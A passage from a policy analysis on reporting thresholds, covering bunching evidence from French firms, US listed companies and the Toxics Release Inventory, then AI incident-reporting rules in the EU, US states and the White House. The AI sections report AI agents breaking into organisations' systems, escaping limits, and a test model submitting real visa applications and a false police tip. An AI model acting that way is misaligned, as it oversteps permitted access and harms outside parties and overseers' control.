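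In 2025 EPA counted against the programme the absence of policies that had not yet been chosen in 2009, when the agency deliberately gathered data for them. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, object that EPA dismisses the many uses that other federal bodies, states and companies make of the data. They also warn that EPA's legal argument, if courts accept it, would limit what the agency can collect in future.

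The cost figures support a smaller change than the one EPA proposed. About 8,200 facilities and suppliers report each year, and EPA (2025) expects the proposal to save $303 million annually. Oil and gas companies account for $256 million of that, and all other industries for $47 million. EPA could therefore have addressed most of the cost by simplifying the oil and gas rules and keeping the rest of the programme. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, suggests considering ways to cut costs instead of repealing the programme.

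R Street Institute's *If States Replace the Federal GHGRP, New Programs Will Be More Expensive* (2025) points out that states tend to set lower thresholds. California and Washington use 10,000 tonnes, New York has proposed the same, and Oregon uses 2,500. Lowering the threshold from 25,000 tonnes to 10,000 costs $1.42 for each extra tonne reported, according to R Street's figures, which appear to be EPA's 2009 estimates adjusted for inflation. A company that operates in several states might also have to follow several sets of rules. Repealing the federal duty could therefore leave some companies with more reporting to do.

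States have continued to expand their programmes. New York has since adopted its rule, partly to guard against a federal repeal, and Washington has cut its threshold for electric power companies from 10,000 tonnes to anything above zero, starting with 2027 emissions. But some state rules depend on the federal one. New Jersey's rule for gas utilities uses EPA's measurement methods, so a repeal could make it unworkable, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026).

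Many businesses asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme. Some need the data to satisfy foreign governments or to show customers that their products have low emissions. These companies had already paid to set up their reporting systems, and a federal record that buyers trust is worth more to them than one they compile themselves. Senators from both parties also urged EPA to withdraw the proposal, citing investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of American energy exports.

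By late October 2026 EPA had still not made a final decision, and its head had indicated that month that the scope of a final rule was unsettled. The duty to report therefore remains in force, but nobody has yet had to report emissions for 2025. EPA first moved the deadline for those reports from March to October 2026, and then to 10 March 2027, saying it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its reporting software was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the second delay on 22 October (National Law Review, *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, 2026). Reports for 2026 are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025.

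## How organisations respond to size thresholds

A firm slightly above a cutoff can avoid reporting entirely by becoming slightly smaller, or by appearing to. The coverage calculations for the solvent industry did not account for this because they treated each firm's size as fixed. A regulator that makes the same assumption will receive fewer reports than it planned for, and may wrongly take a fall in reports as a sign that risk has fallen.

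The usual sign of avoidance is bunching, an excess of organisations just below a threshold. Economists first studied it in taxation, where people have a reason to declare income just below the point where a higher rate begins.

### Measuring bunching

Economists cannot observe what size firms would have been without a rule, so they estimate it. They count firms in narrow size bands, leave out the bands near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend it across the gap. They then compare the curve with the actual counts.

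In a hypothetical country, firms with at least 100 staff must report safety incidents. Well away from 100, each size band of ten staff has 20 fewer firms than the band below it, so an economist assumes the same pattern would have held near the threshold without the reporting rule.

| Staff | Firms expected without the law | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
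| 80–89 | 160 | 165 | +5 |
| 90–99 | 140 | 185 | +45 |
| 100–109 | 120 | 80 | −40 |
| 110–119 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 120–129 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

There are 50 more firms than expected just below the threshold and 50 fewer just above it. The two numbers should roughly match if firms moved from one side to the other. To compare different kinds of rules, economists often divide the excess by the number of firms expected in an average band. Here that is 50 divided by 150, or a third. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public contracts in Colombia, uses this measure.

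The counts also allow a rough estimate of what the law costs firms. The gap ends at 119 staff, so the largest firms that avoided the law gave up about 20 jobs to get down to 99. If each job would have earned $5,000 a year in profit, avoiding the law must be worth about $100,000 a year to such a firm. Larger firms would have to give up more than that. Another 170 firms stayed between 100 and 119 staff even though avoiding the law would apparently have been more profitable, perhaps because they could not easily cut jobs.

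*Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a paper on money laundering, sets out two assumptions that these estimates need. Firms must move in only one direction and not too far, and the distribution without the rule must be smooth enough to estimate from firms well away from the threshold. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) explains that the data can't confirm the second assumption, because they don't show the shape of that distribution inside the affected range. If 330 firms instead of 300 would have had between 80 and 99 staff without the rule, the excess is only 20, although every observed count is the same. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) makes the more general point that very different responses to a rule can produce identical data.

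Changes in a rule provide better evidence. The Colombian thresholds depend on each public body's budget and change every January. If the rule causes contracts to cluster, the cluster should move with the threshold, but a cluster at a convenient round number should stay where it is. Contract types with no value limit should show no cluster.

The method also needs many organisations near the threshold. In the ten-firm solvent industry, one firm just below the cutoff would prove nothing.

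### Firms that stay smaller

Bunching does not show how firms got below the threshold. They may really have stayed smaller, with fewer workers and less output. The best-known evidence for this comes from France. Many French labour laws applied only to firms with 50 or more workers, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and to send the labour ministry detailed information about staff. In 2000 far fewer French manufacturers had exactly 50 workers than had 49. American firms, which faced no such rule, showed no bulge below 50.

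Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and the laws act like a tax on firms that reach 50 workers. They estimated the tax that would best explain the actual distribution of firms, and found that the laws cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, because the laws kept some productive firms too small and wages did not fall to compensate. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%.

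These figures would overstate the effect of a reporting duty on its own. The French threshold brought in many obligations, and a works council is a much larger commitment than an occasional form. The GDP loss also comes from the model, so it is less certain than the bunching. Some firms counted as having 49 workers may have hired a fiftieth and left that worker off the return, so the French study is evidence of real shrinkage only to the extent that firms reported their staff honestly.

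### Firms that change the number

American listed companies found a way to get below a threshold without shrinking their business. Several disclosure rules apply only above a certain public float, which is the market value of the shares held by outside investors. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, examined three of these thresholds using company filings from 1994 to 2018:

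- **$25 million.** From 1992 to 2008, companies with less float than this, and less than $25 million in revenue, could publish shorter reports.
- **$75 million.** Under a 2002 law, companies below this line did not have to hire an outside auditor to check their internal controls.
- **$700 million.** From 2012, newly listed companies below this line were excused from that audit and from several disclosure and accounting rules.

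For each threshold, the researchers compared years when it applied with years when it didn't, so they did not have to assume how company sizes would have been distributed without the rule. Companies bunched just below all three thresholds when the rules were in force, but not in the comparison years. They also did not bunch below arbitrary values where no rule applied.

Companies near the thresholds paid out more in dividends and share buybacks, which reduces the value of the shares, and borrowed more to replace the money. Their investment and the proportion of shares held by insiders did not change. They may also have timed bad news to lower their float, the value of shares held by outside investors. The regulator measures float at the end of the second quarter of a company's financial year, and companies just below the thresholds were more likely to release bad news in that quarter.

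These companies' public float fell while their businesses stayed the same size. If anything, the extra debt made the companies a little riskier, and investors received less information about them.

In the published version of the paper, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used the bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. Near the thresholds, each rule cost companies between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. For the median listed company, the total was 4.3%, or between 2.1% and 6.3% under other assumptions. The figures are net of any benefit to the company itself, such as cheaper capital, but leave out benefits to everyone else, so a regulator can't conclude from them that a rule is not worth having.

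*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* casts more doubt on whether the rules were as burdensome as people often claim. It finds only modest bunching at $75 million, mostly between 2003 and 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. But it also notes that nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold its float down, which is the equivalent of the $5,000 per job in the example above. If avoidance is expensive, even a costly rule will produce little bunching.

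Both papers find bunching at the $75 million threshold from 2003 to 2007, the period Ewens and colleagues used to estimate the response, so they disagree less about the bunching than about what it implies. The bunching later disappeared, which is surprising because Congress made the exemption from the audit permanent in 2010. Compliance had probably become cheaper by then. Ewens doubts that companies hold their float down indefinitely, telling Columbia Business School that a company's ultimate goal is to grow and that it will eventually cross the threshold.

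### Factories that drop out of the data

A reporting threshold can make a regulator's data misleading even when nobody is trying to avoid it. The Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of chemical releases from American industrial sites, is an example. Congress created it in 1986, partly in response to the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where poisonous gas from a pesticide plant killed an estimated 2,000 people. Factories with at least ten full-time staff must report each year if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or use more than 10,000 pounds of it in some other way.

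The reporting threshold is based on how much of a chemical a factory uses, but the inventory records how much it releases. A factory that uses 10,400 pounds of a cleaning solvent and releases 3,000 must report. If it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,900 the next year, it does not have to report, so its recorded releases fall by 3,000 pounds although its actual releases fall by only 100.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, measured how much this mattered in Massachusetts. An earlier version appeared in EPA's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Massachusetts suited the study because factories there had to report their use of each chemical as well as their releases, and the form included an optional question about why a factory had stopped reporting a chemical.

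In 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999, a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next. Factories answered an optional question about the reason in about a third of these cases, and two-thirds of those answers were that the factory still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. Bennear predicted the reason in the other cases from the year and the factory's industry, releases and distance from the threshold. She then estimated the missing releases in three ways.

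| Assumed releases after a factory fell below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Shrinking by about 5% a year | 36% |
| Unchanged from the last report | 31% |

Anyone who adds up the inventory's reported figures makes the first assumption. On the last assumption, factories that had stopped reporting accounted for 23 of the 54 percentage points of apparent improvement, or roughly 40%.

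That 40% is an upper limit. It assumes that factories kept releasing the same amount indefinitely, and it depends on Bennear's predictions for the factories that gave no reason. Counting only those that said they had fallen below the threshold reduces it to 15%. There is some evidence for the assumption of unchanged releases. In 287 cases, a factory later rose above the threshold and reported again, releasing slightly more on average than before it stopped reporting.

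Comparisons between factories were distorted more than the trend was. Under the same pessimistic assumptions, 45% of factories were ranked in the wrong quarter. Two-thirds of those ranked in the cleanest quarter belonged in a dirtier one, while 24% of those ranked in the dirtiest quarter belonged in a cleaner one. An inspector who relied on the rankings would therefore be more likely to overlook a dirty factory than to pursue a clean one.

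In Bennear's data, factories closer to the threshold were more likely to say they had fallen below it. Avoidance would produce this pattern, but a factory near the threshold also needs only a small, innocent reduction to cross it, so the data do not show that factories were dodging the rule. The Massachusetts law was meant to make factories use fewer toxic chemicals, and many of those that fell below the threshold had done what the state wanted, but their remaining releases disappeared from the record.

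The national figure could be higher or lower. Massachusetts factories reported releases averaging about 23,000 pounds, compared with 166,000 elsewhere, and the state pressed them harder to cut their use.

### What regulators can do about it

The simplest response is to ask why an organisation has stopped reporting. Bennear suggested adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form. This would show how many reports had stopped because of the threshold, though it would not recover any missing releases. An official from the inventory programme replied at the workshop that neither this nor abolishing the thresholds was going to happen. The agency was then looking for ways to reduce paperwork, and one option was to raise the thresholds.

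Regulators can also lower the threshold. In January 2001 EPA cut the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Facilities that had not reported the year before accounted for about half of the increase in releases, or less than 8% of the new total. EPA had estimated the first-year cost at $80 million. That may be justified for a metal as poisonous as lead, but it would be hard to justify for every chemical. The other remedies leave the threshold unchanged and make it harder to exploit.

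If a reporting law applies at 250 staff, a company with 300 could split itself into two companies of 150 to avoid reporting. Counting the staff of all companies under common ownership together defeats this. It takes the regulator some effort, because the law has to define control and officials need to know who owns each company. It can also require a small firm to report merely because a large group has bought it.

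None of the three studies tests this remedy, though Massachusetts applied a similar idea to chemicals. A factory that processes 20,000 pounds of a chemical and uses 9,000 pounds in another way is below both federal limits. Once a factory exceeds a federal limit for at least one chemical, Massachusetts adds the two amounts together and applies a single limit of 10,000 pounds. Many factories still dropped out of the data, so combining amounts prevents artificial splitting but not the loss of information when a whole organisation falls below the threshold.

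A size measured on a single day is open to manipulation, as the timing of bad news suggests. An average over a year or more is harder to influence. How the years are combined also matters. Under the old $25 million rule, a small company lost its privileges only after exceeding a limit for two years in a row. A company whose float alternated between $30 million and $24 million would never have lost them, although its two-year average was always $27 million. Even under this rule, companies bunched just below the limit.

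Averaging headcount over a year delays the reporting duty for firms that grow quickly. A firm that grows steadily from 150 staff to 300 in a year has an average of 225, and would stay exempt from a 250-staff rule for another year. In an industry where new firms take on serious risks early, that delay could do more harm than the manipulation that averaging prevents.

**Keeping firms covered after they shrink.** EPA's greenhouse gas rules make a facility keep reporting for up to five years after its emissions fall. In Massachusetts, factories that fell below the threshold each year removed between 2% and 4% of the previous year's releases from the record, and the losses accumulated. A five-year rule would have kept the factories that dropped out most recently in the record. The drawback is that firms that have really become smaller or safer must keep filing reports of declining value.

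The rule also doesn't address firms that stay below the threshold, and may give them more reason to stay there. A newly listed company that loses its privileges at $700 million can't regain them by shrinking, and companies still bunched just below that threshold. The permanence may not have caused the bunching, since the privileges were valuable in themselves. But a firm that expects one good year to bring years of duties has more to gain from staying just below the threshold.

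Bunching depends on how much costs rise at the threshold. In the invented country, a firm would give up 20 jobs to avoid a cost of $100,000. If the law instead added five duties of $20,000 each at five different sizes, a firm would give up no more than four jobs to avoid any one of them.

This remedy has the most direct evidence of any. From 2007, companies with less than $700 million in float had 15 extra days to file their reports, and Ewens and colleagues found no bunching at that threshold before 2012. Bunching appeared only when the same threshold began to determine whether newly listed companies received the larger set of exemptions. The comparison is imperfect because it involves partly different companies, but the contrast is large.

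Graduated duties make the law more complicated, and firms have to check their size against several thresholds instead of one. Some duties, such as reporting an accident, are also hard to divide because an organisation either reports or doesn't, although the law can require a short notice from small organisations and a full investigation from large ones.

A law can require every organisation, whatever its size, to report certain events. Under such a law, Larkfield Solvents would have had to report the leak that put three workers in hospital, even though it had only 40 staff at the time. Because the duty doesn't depend on size, no firm gains by staying small, splitting up or moving debt around. Firms also avoid the yearly cost of measuring themselves against a threshold, and most would never have to file anything.

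But every firm, however small, has to know about the duty and recognise a reportable event when it happens. American hospitals, which are large and heavily regulated, reported only about one in twelve of the events their states required them to report. A workshop with ten staff would probably do no better unless the trigger were as obvious as a death or an explosion. The regulator also has no list of firms to expect reports from.

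If the duty to report depends on the size of the event instead of the size of the firm, firms may try to avoid it by making events appear smaller. Money launderers do something similar when they split a large sum into deposits below the amount that triggers an alert, a practice called smurfing. A firm could describe one serious failure as several minor ones, or send an injured worker home instead of to hospital. Neither the French study nor the two American ones shows how often this would happen, so the case for event-triggered duties rests mainly on their removing avoidance based on firm size.

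## How AI incident reporting moved from pledges towards legal duties

A firm has no reason to avoid a reporting threshold until a law attaches a duty to it. In Europe and the United States, the first duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, under the EU's AI Act. Before then, governments had mostly collected promises from developers, hardly any of which concerned incidents.

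### The pledges of 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more joined in September. They promised to test models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to help outsiders report weaknesses in the companies' systems to them. This last promise did not commit a company to tell the government when its own model caused harm.

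Sixteen companies, including developers from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, signed another set of pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a policy setting out which risks from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them, but this promise did not require it to disclose accidents.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 came closer to incident reporting, but it covers only what members tell one another, and no regulator can punish a member for not sharing information.

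Public pledges have some indirect legal force in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that deceives its customers, and a false promise about safety may count as deception. Vague promises are hard to enforce, since a company that promised to share information can usually point to something it shared.

### Compulsory disclosure by executive order

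President Biden went further in October 2023 with an executive order on AI. It required developers to give the Commerce Department information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including training plans, protections against theft, and safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

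These reports were compulsory, but were periodic disclosures, not incident reports. In September 2024 the department proposed to collect them quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Trump ended the reporting duty by executive order less than fifteen months after it began. He left the 1950 Act in place, so his administration could have demanded similar information under its own order.

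### The EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it only since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

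A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, accompanies the duty. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, so it must find its own way to show that its arrangements are adequate, and it still has to report serious incidents.

The Commission's new powers were soon tested. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that the Act clearly required a report, because the attack may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. If they are right, OpenAI prompted an investigation by sending a report it could have withheld, which is unlikely to encourage other developers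 to report in doubtful cases.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model faces no fine under the Act for failing to report.

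New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta note that both use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. New York assigned a new office in its Department of Financial Services to receive reports. The state's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also opened a registration portal for developers in November 2026, before the rest of the law applied. Registration gives officials a list of companies that may have to report, so they can at least ask a company that has filed no reports whether it has had any incidents.

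The maximum fines differ greatly between these laws. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue has an incident that all of them cover. Reporting it would cost the developer $5 million in lost business. If the developer hides it, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, in which case the developer loses the same $5 million and also pays a fine.

| Maximum fine | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
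|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $1 million |
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York) | $5 million | $1.2 million |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York) | $5 million | $1.6 million |
| $300 million (EU) | $5 million | $61 million |

In this example the American fines barely affect the decision, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. A company may still report because its lawyers insist on obeying the law or because an employee might expose it if it doesn't. But a legal duty with a small fine can leave a large company with much the same financial incentives as a pledge.

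The definitions may weaken the state laws more than the fines do. Fischer and Presta conclude that, by the end of November 2026, no known case of an AI agent escaping its limits had clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. If they are right, developers could have chosen not to report any of these cases to California's emergency office without breaking SB 53.

### The September accord

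By then, AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems without being told to. Developers often disclosed these cases weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The incidents put pressure on the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in regulating AI.

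On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
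- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

None of the four layers involves telling the government about an incident. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions only reports from a company's own teams and auditors to its board. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose its own.

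Trump called the accord "morally binding". He then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department.

### The visa applications and the October demand

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the task force's first case, which came from Anthropic. The company had been testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

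Anthropic informed the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application. The next day it published an account of this and other incidents, including one in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither of these two incidents did much damage, but in both a model contacted real public authorities when it should have stayed inside a test.

The task force responded the same day by stating that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, and applied it to all AI companies, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the story in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and Aydogan (2026) summarises their account in *Trump administration mandates AI incident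 reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

Its leaders also warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning is understandable after a five-month gap. But Anthropic had itself reported the incident to the government, and other developers could conclude that the administration treats companies that report incidents more harshly than those that stay silent.

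### Building a process after announcing the duty

When the task force made its demand, companies had no agreed reporting form, no common list of reportable events and no single office to contact. The task force began to fill these gaps at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Members put Michael in charge of designing a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They also adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Adopting the charter started a 120-day period for the task force's work, which ends on 12 February 2027. Stan adds that, according to the White House, members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

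The following day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. It includes channels for developers to report incidents and near misses to the agencies.

The government needs people who can understand incident reports. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's small centre for AI standards, but it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political considerations could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Answering to the White House would also make it harder for the centre to offer AI developers the independence that NASA offers pilots.

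### November's advice on liability

In October the administration talked mainly about holding companies responsible. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, described it as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. By 12 November, when the task force met at the White House, the administration was also looking for ways to reduce companies' fear of liability.

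Three accounts of the meeting differ on who would benefit from liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* describes an effort to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. This Arabic report relays Bloomberg and credits Semafor with earlier details. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for twelve months, and perhaps longer. CNA, relying on an administration spokesperson, describes options for protecting providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, likewise writes of companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

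If a developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a bank, regulators would go easier on the bank under the narrower accounts, and might also go easier on the developer under Bloomberg's. The narrower version seems more likely because a spokesperson's statement supports it and two outlets describe it in similar terms, though the task force may have discussed both. CNA separately mentions Michael's progress on standards for developers' own reports.

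Either way, the task force only gave advice. An agency can decline to follow it, and the advice cannot stop the bank's customers from suing or California's attorney general from enforcing SB 53. CIRCIA's protections are much firmer because they are set by statute. A developer that reports in the eleventh month of the twelve-month period also needs to know whether protection covers everything reported during that period or only agency action taken within it. If it covers only agency action, an agency can wait until the period ends and then act.

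CNA also noted that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December. The task force was seeking informal relief from regulators when one of the few relevant statutory protections was about to end.

### The December dates

Officials met the accord's signatories on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. CNA (2026) lists what they agreed:

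- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but they do not make the accord legally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding". A company that has no auditor on 1 January will be embarrassed but will not be fined. None of the deadlines covers reporting incidents to the government, although the task force had sounded firm on that subject in October.

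### Whether the October demand is a duty

One argument for calling it a duty is that the leaders of the task force that made it include the head of the FTC, which can sue companies, and a senior defence official whose department is a large customer for technology. Shorouk News reports that the FTC had made preparations for legal action against AI companies over product safety within days of the accord. Clayton said on 17 October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. A developer that conceals such a hack risks being held responsible for both the hack and the concealment, even if no statute makes the concealment an offence.

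The TSA's 2021 pipeline directive is a precedent for a binding American reporting duty with no stated fine. Many legal duties start with few details, and regulators add more later.

But the TSA issued its directive under a power that Congress had given it. Aydogan's summary of the October statement mentions no such authority, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report these incidents. A press statement alone does not give courts grounds to fine a company. The administration's language was also inconsistent. Eight days after the task force said that reporting was compulsory, MeriTalk (2026) described the task force as still "considering mandatory reporting requirements", which suggests that the duty did not yet exist.

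The philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something, as when a gunman demands money, from having an obligation to do it. The October demand may oblige a developer in this sense, because a developer that refuses could lose contracts or face an investigation. But the demand creates no legal obligation, so it doesn't create a mandatory regime.

The distinction affects which companies are likely to comply. The six signatories have a lot to lose from a quarrel with the administration, so they will probably report, at least when they expect someone to find out anyway. A developer with no federal contracts and little public profile has less to lose. Because the demand rests on pressure, the next administration could also drop it without revoking anything.

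The government could turn part of the demand into a legal duty without a new statute. The FTC can order companies to answer written questions and file special reports, and can seek penalties if they refuse. NHTSA used a comparable power to require reports of crashes involving automated driving. An order to a few named developers would be narrower than the October statement, which covered all AI companies, but a court could enforce the order.

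### Federal bills and state law

A federal statute would settle whether AI developers must report incidents. Proposals include the Moran bill, the FRONTIER Act and draft legislation from Anthropic, but none had given developers a clear federal duty to report by the end of November 2026. A bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature. A company's draft is further from becoming law because a member of Congress must first introduce it as a bill.

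Federal bills could matter as much for their effect on state law as for the duties they create. Congress can set a minimum and leave states free to require more, or it can override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 took effect on schedule.

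A federal law that overrode state reporting duties could leave a gap while regulators wrote the federal rule. CIRCIA's rule was still unfinished after four years. If Congress passed an AI reporting law on the same model in 2027 that cancelled state duties immediately, and the federal rule took four years, American developers would have no statutory duty to report incidents until 2031. Congress could avoid this by keeping state duties in force until the federal one begins.

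SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, but if it makes that choice and fails to comply, it breaks California law. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that is not otherwise binding, without any action by Congress. Companies would also avoid sending two versions of the same report.

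### Which triggers fit

The four triggers from earlier cases (a shock, measured non-participation, pressure from firms that already report, and a deadline) fit the AI measures unevenly.

| Step | Legal force | Closest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| White House, Seoul and Frontier Model Forum pledges, 2023–2025 | Voluntary | None, since no duty followed directly |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Compulsory disclosure, revoked in 2025 | None |
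| EU AI Act, 2025 | Legal duty, with fines since August 2026 | A deadline, for the timing only |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | Legal duty, with fines for large developers | Pressure from a firm that already disclosed |
| New York and Illinois laws, 2027 | Legal duties not yet in force | None; they largely followed California |
| September accord, 2026 | Voluntary | A shock |
| October demand, 2026 | Political pressure without a stated legal basis | A shock |
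| November advice, 2026 | Advice to agencies | None, since it eased the pressure |
| December dates, 2026 | Voluntary | A deadline with no penalty |

The shock best explains the federal steps of autumn 2026. Shorouk News attributes the task force to public concern about catastrophic risks, which grew too strong for the administration to ignore after a series of breaches. The visa applications were comparatively minor, but they happened on the government's own website, and the task force made its demand within a day of hearing about them. It reacted even faster than the TSA did after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but produced something much weaker.

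The European and Californian duties came before these incidents. Lawmakers acted mainly out of fear of what AI might do, a motive that none of the four triggers covers. The EU added its rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the Act, after ChatGPT had shown how quickly such models could spread. The duty then took effect on dates set in the Act, without another vote, whereas Britain's 2013 date was only for reviewing pay reporting.

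Pressure from firms is also clearer in California than in any of the earlier cases. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, arguing that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety disclosures to compete. It already published much of what the bill would require, so it would have to change less than a rival that published nothing. However, industry groups opposed the bill, and Anthropic's endorsement probably mattered less than the governor's expert report, which had recommended this kind of reporting.

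Nobody has measured non-participation, which is harder to measure for incidents than for pay data. Reporters and researchers have found AI incidents that developers disclosed late, but they cannot tell what share of all incidents these are. A developer may be the only one who knows that an incident happened.

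## Which AI developers must report: compute, revenue and spending thresholds

Laws and bills on frontier AI use a developer's size to determine whether it must report incidents. They measure size by the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, or its spending on AI. A developer can be very large on one measure and very small on another. Outsiders can often tell whether a developer is large enough to have to report an incident, even though they may not know that one has happened.

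The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, regardless of revenue. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The state can fine only these larger developers.

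| Law or proposal | Size tests | Who must report incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, as a default | Developers of models above the compute line, or of others the Commission designates |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; for heavier duties, also revenue above $500 million a year | Every developer above the compute line |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 operations; "large" developers also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; for "very large" ones the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion | Every developer above the compute line |
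| Anthropic's draft (federal) | A very large model, plus either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Only developers that pass both the model test and the money test |

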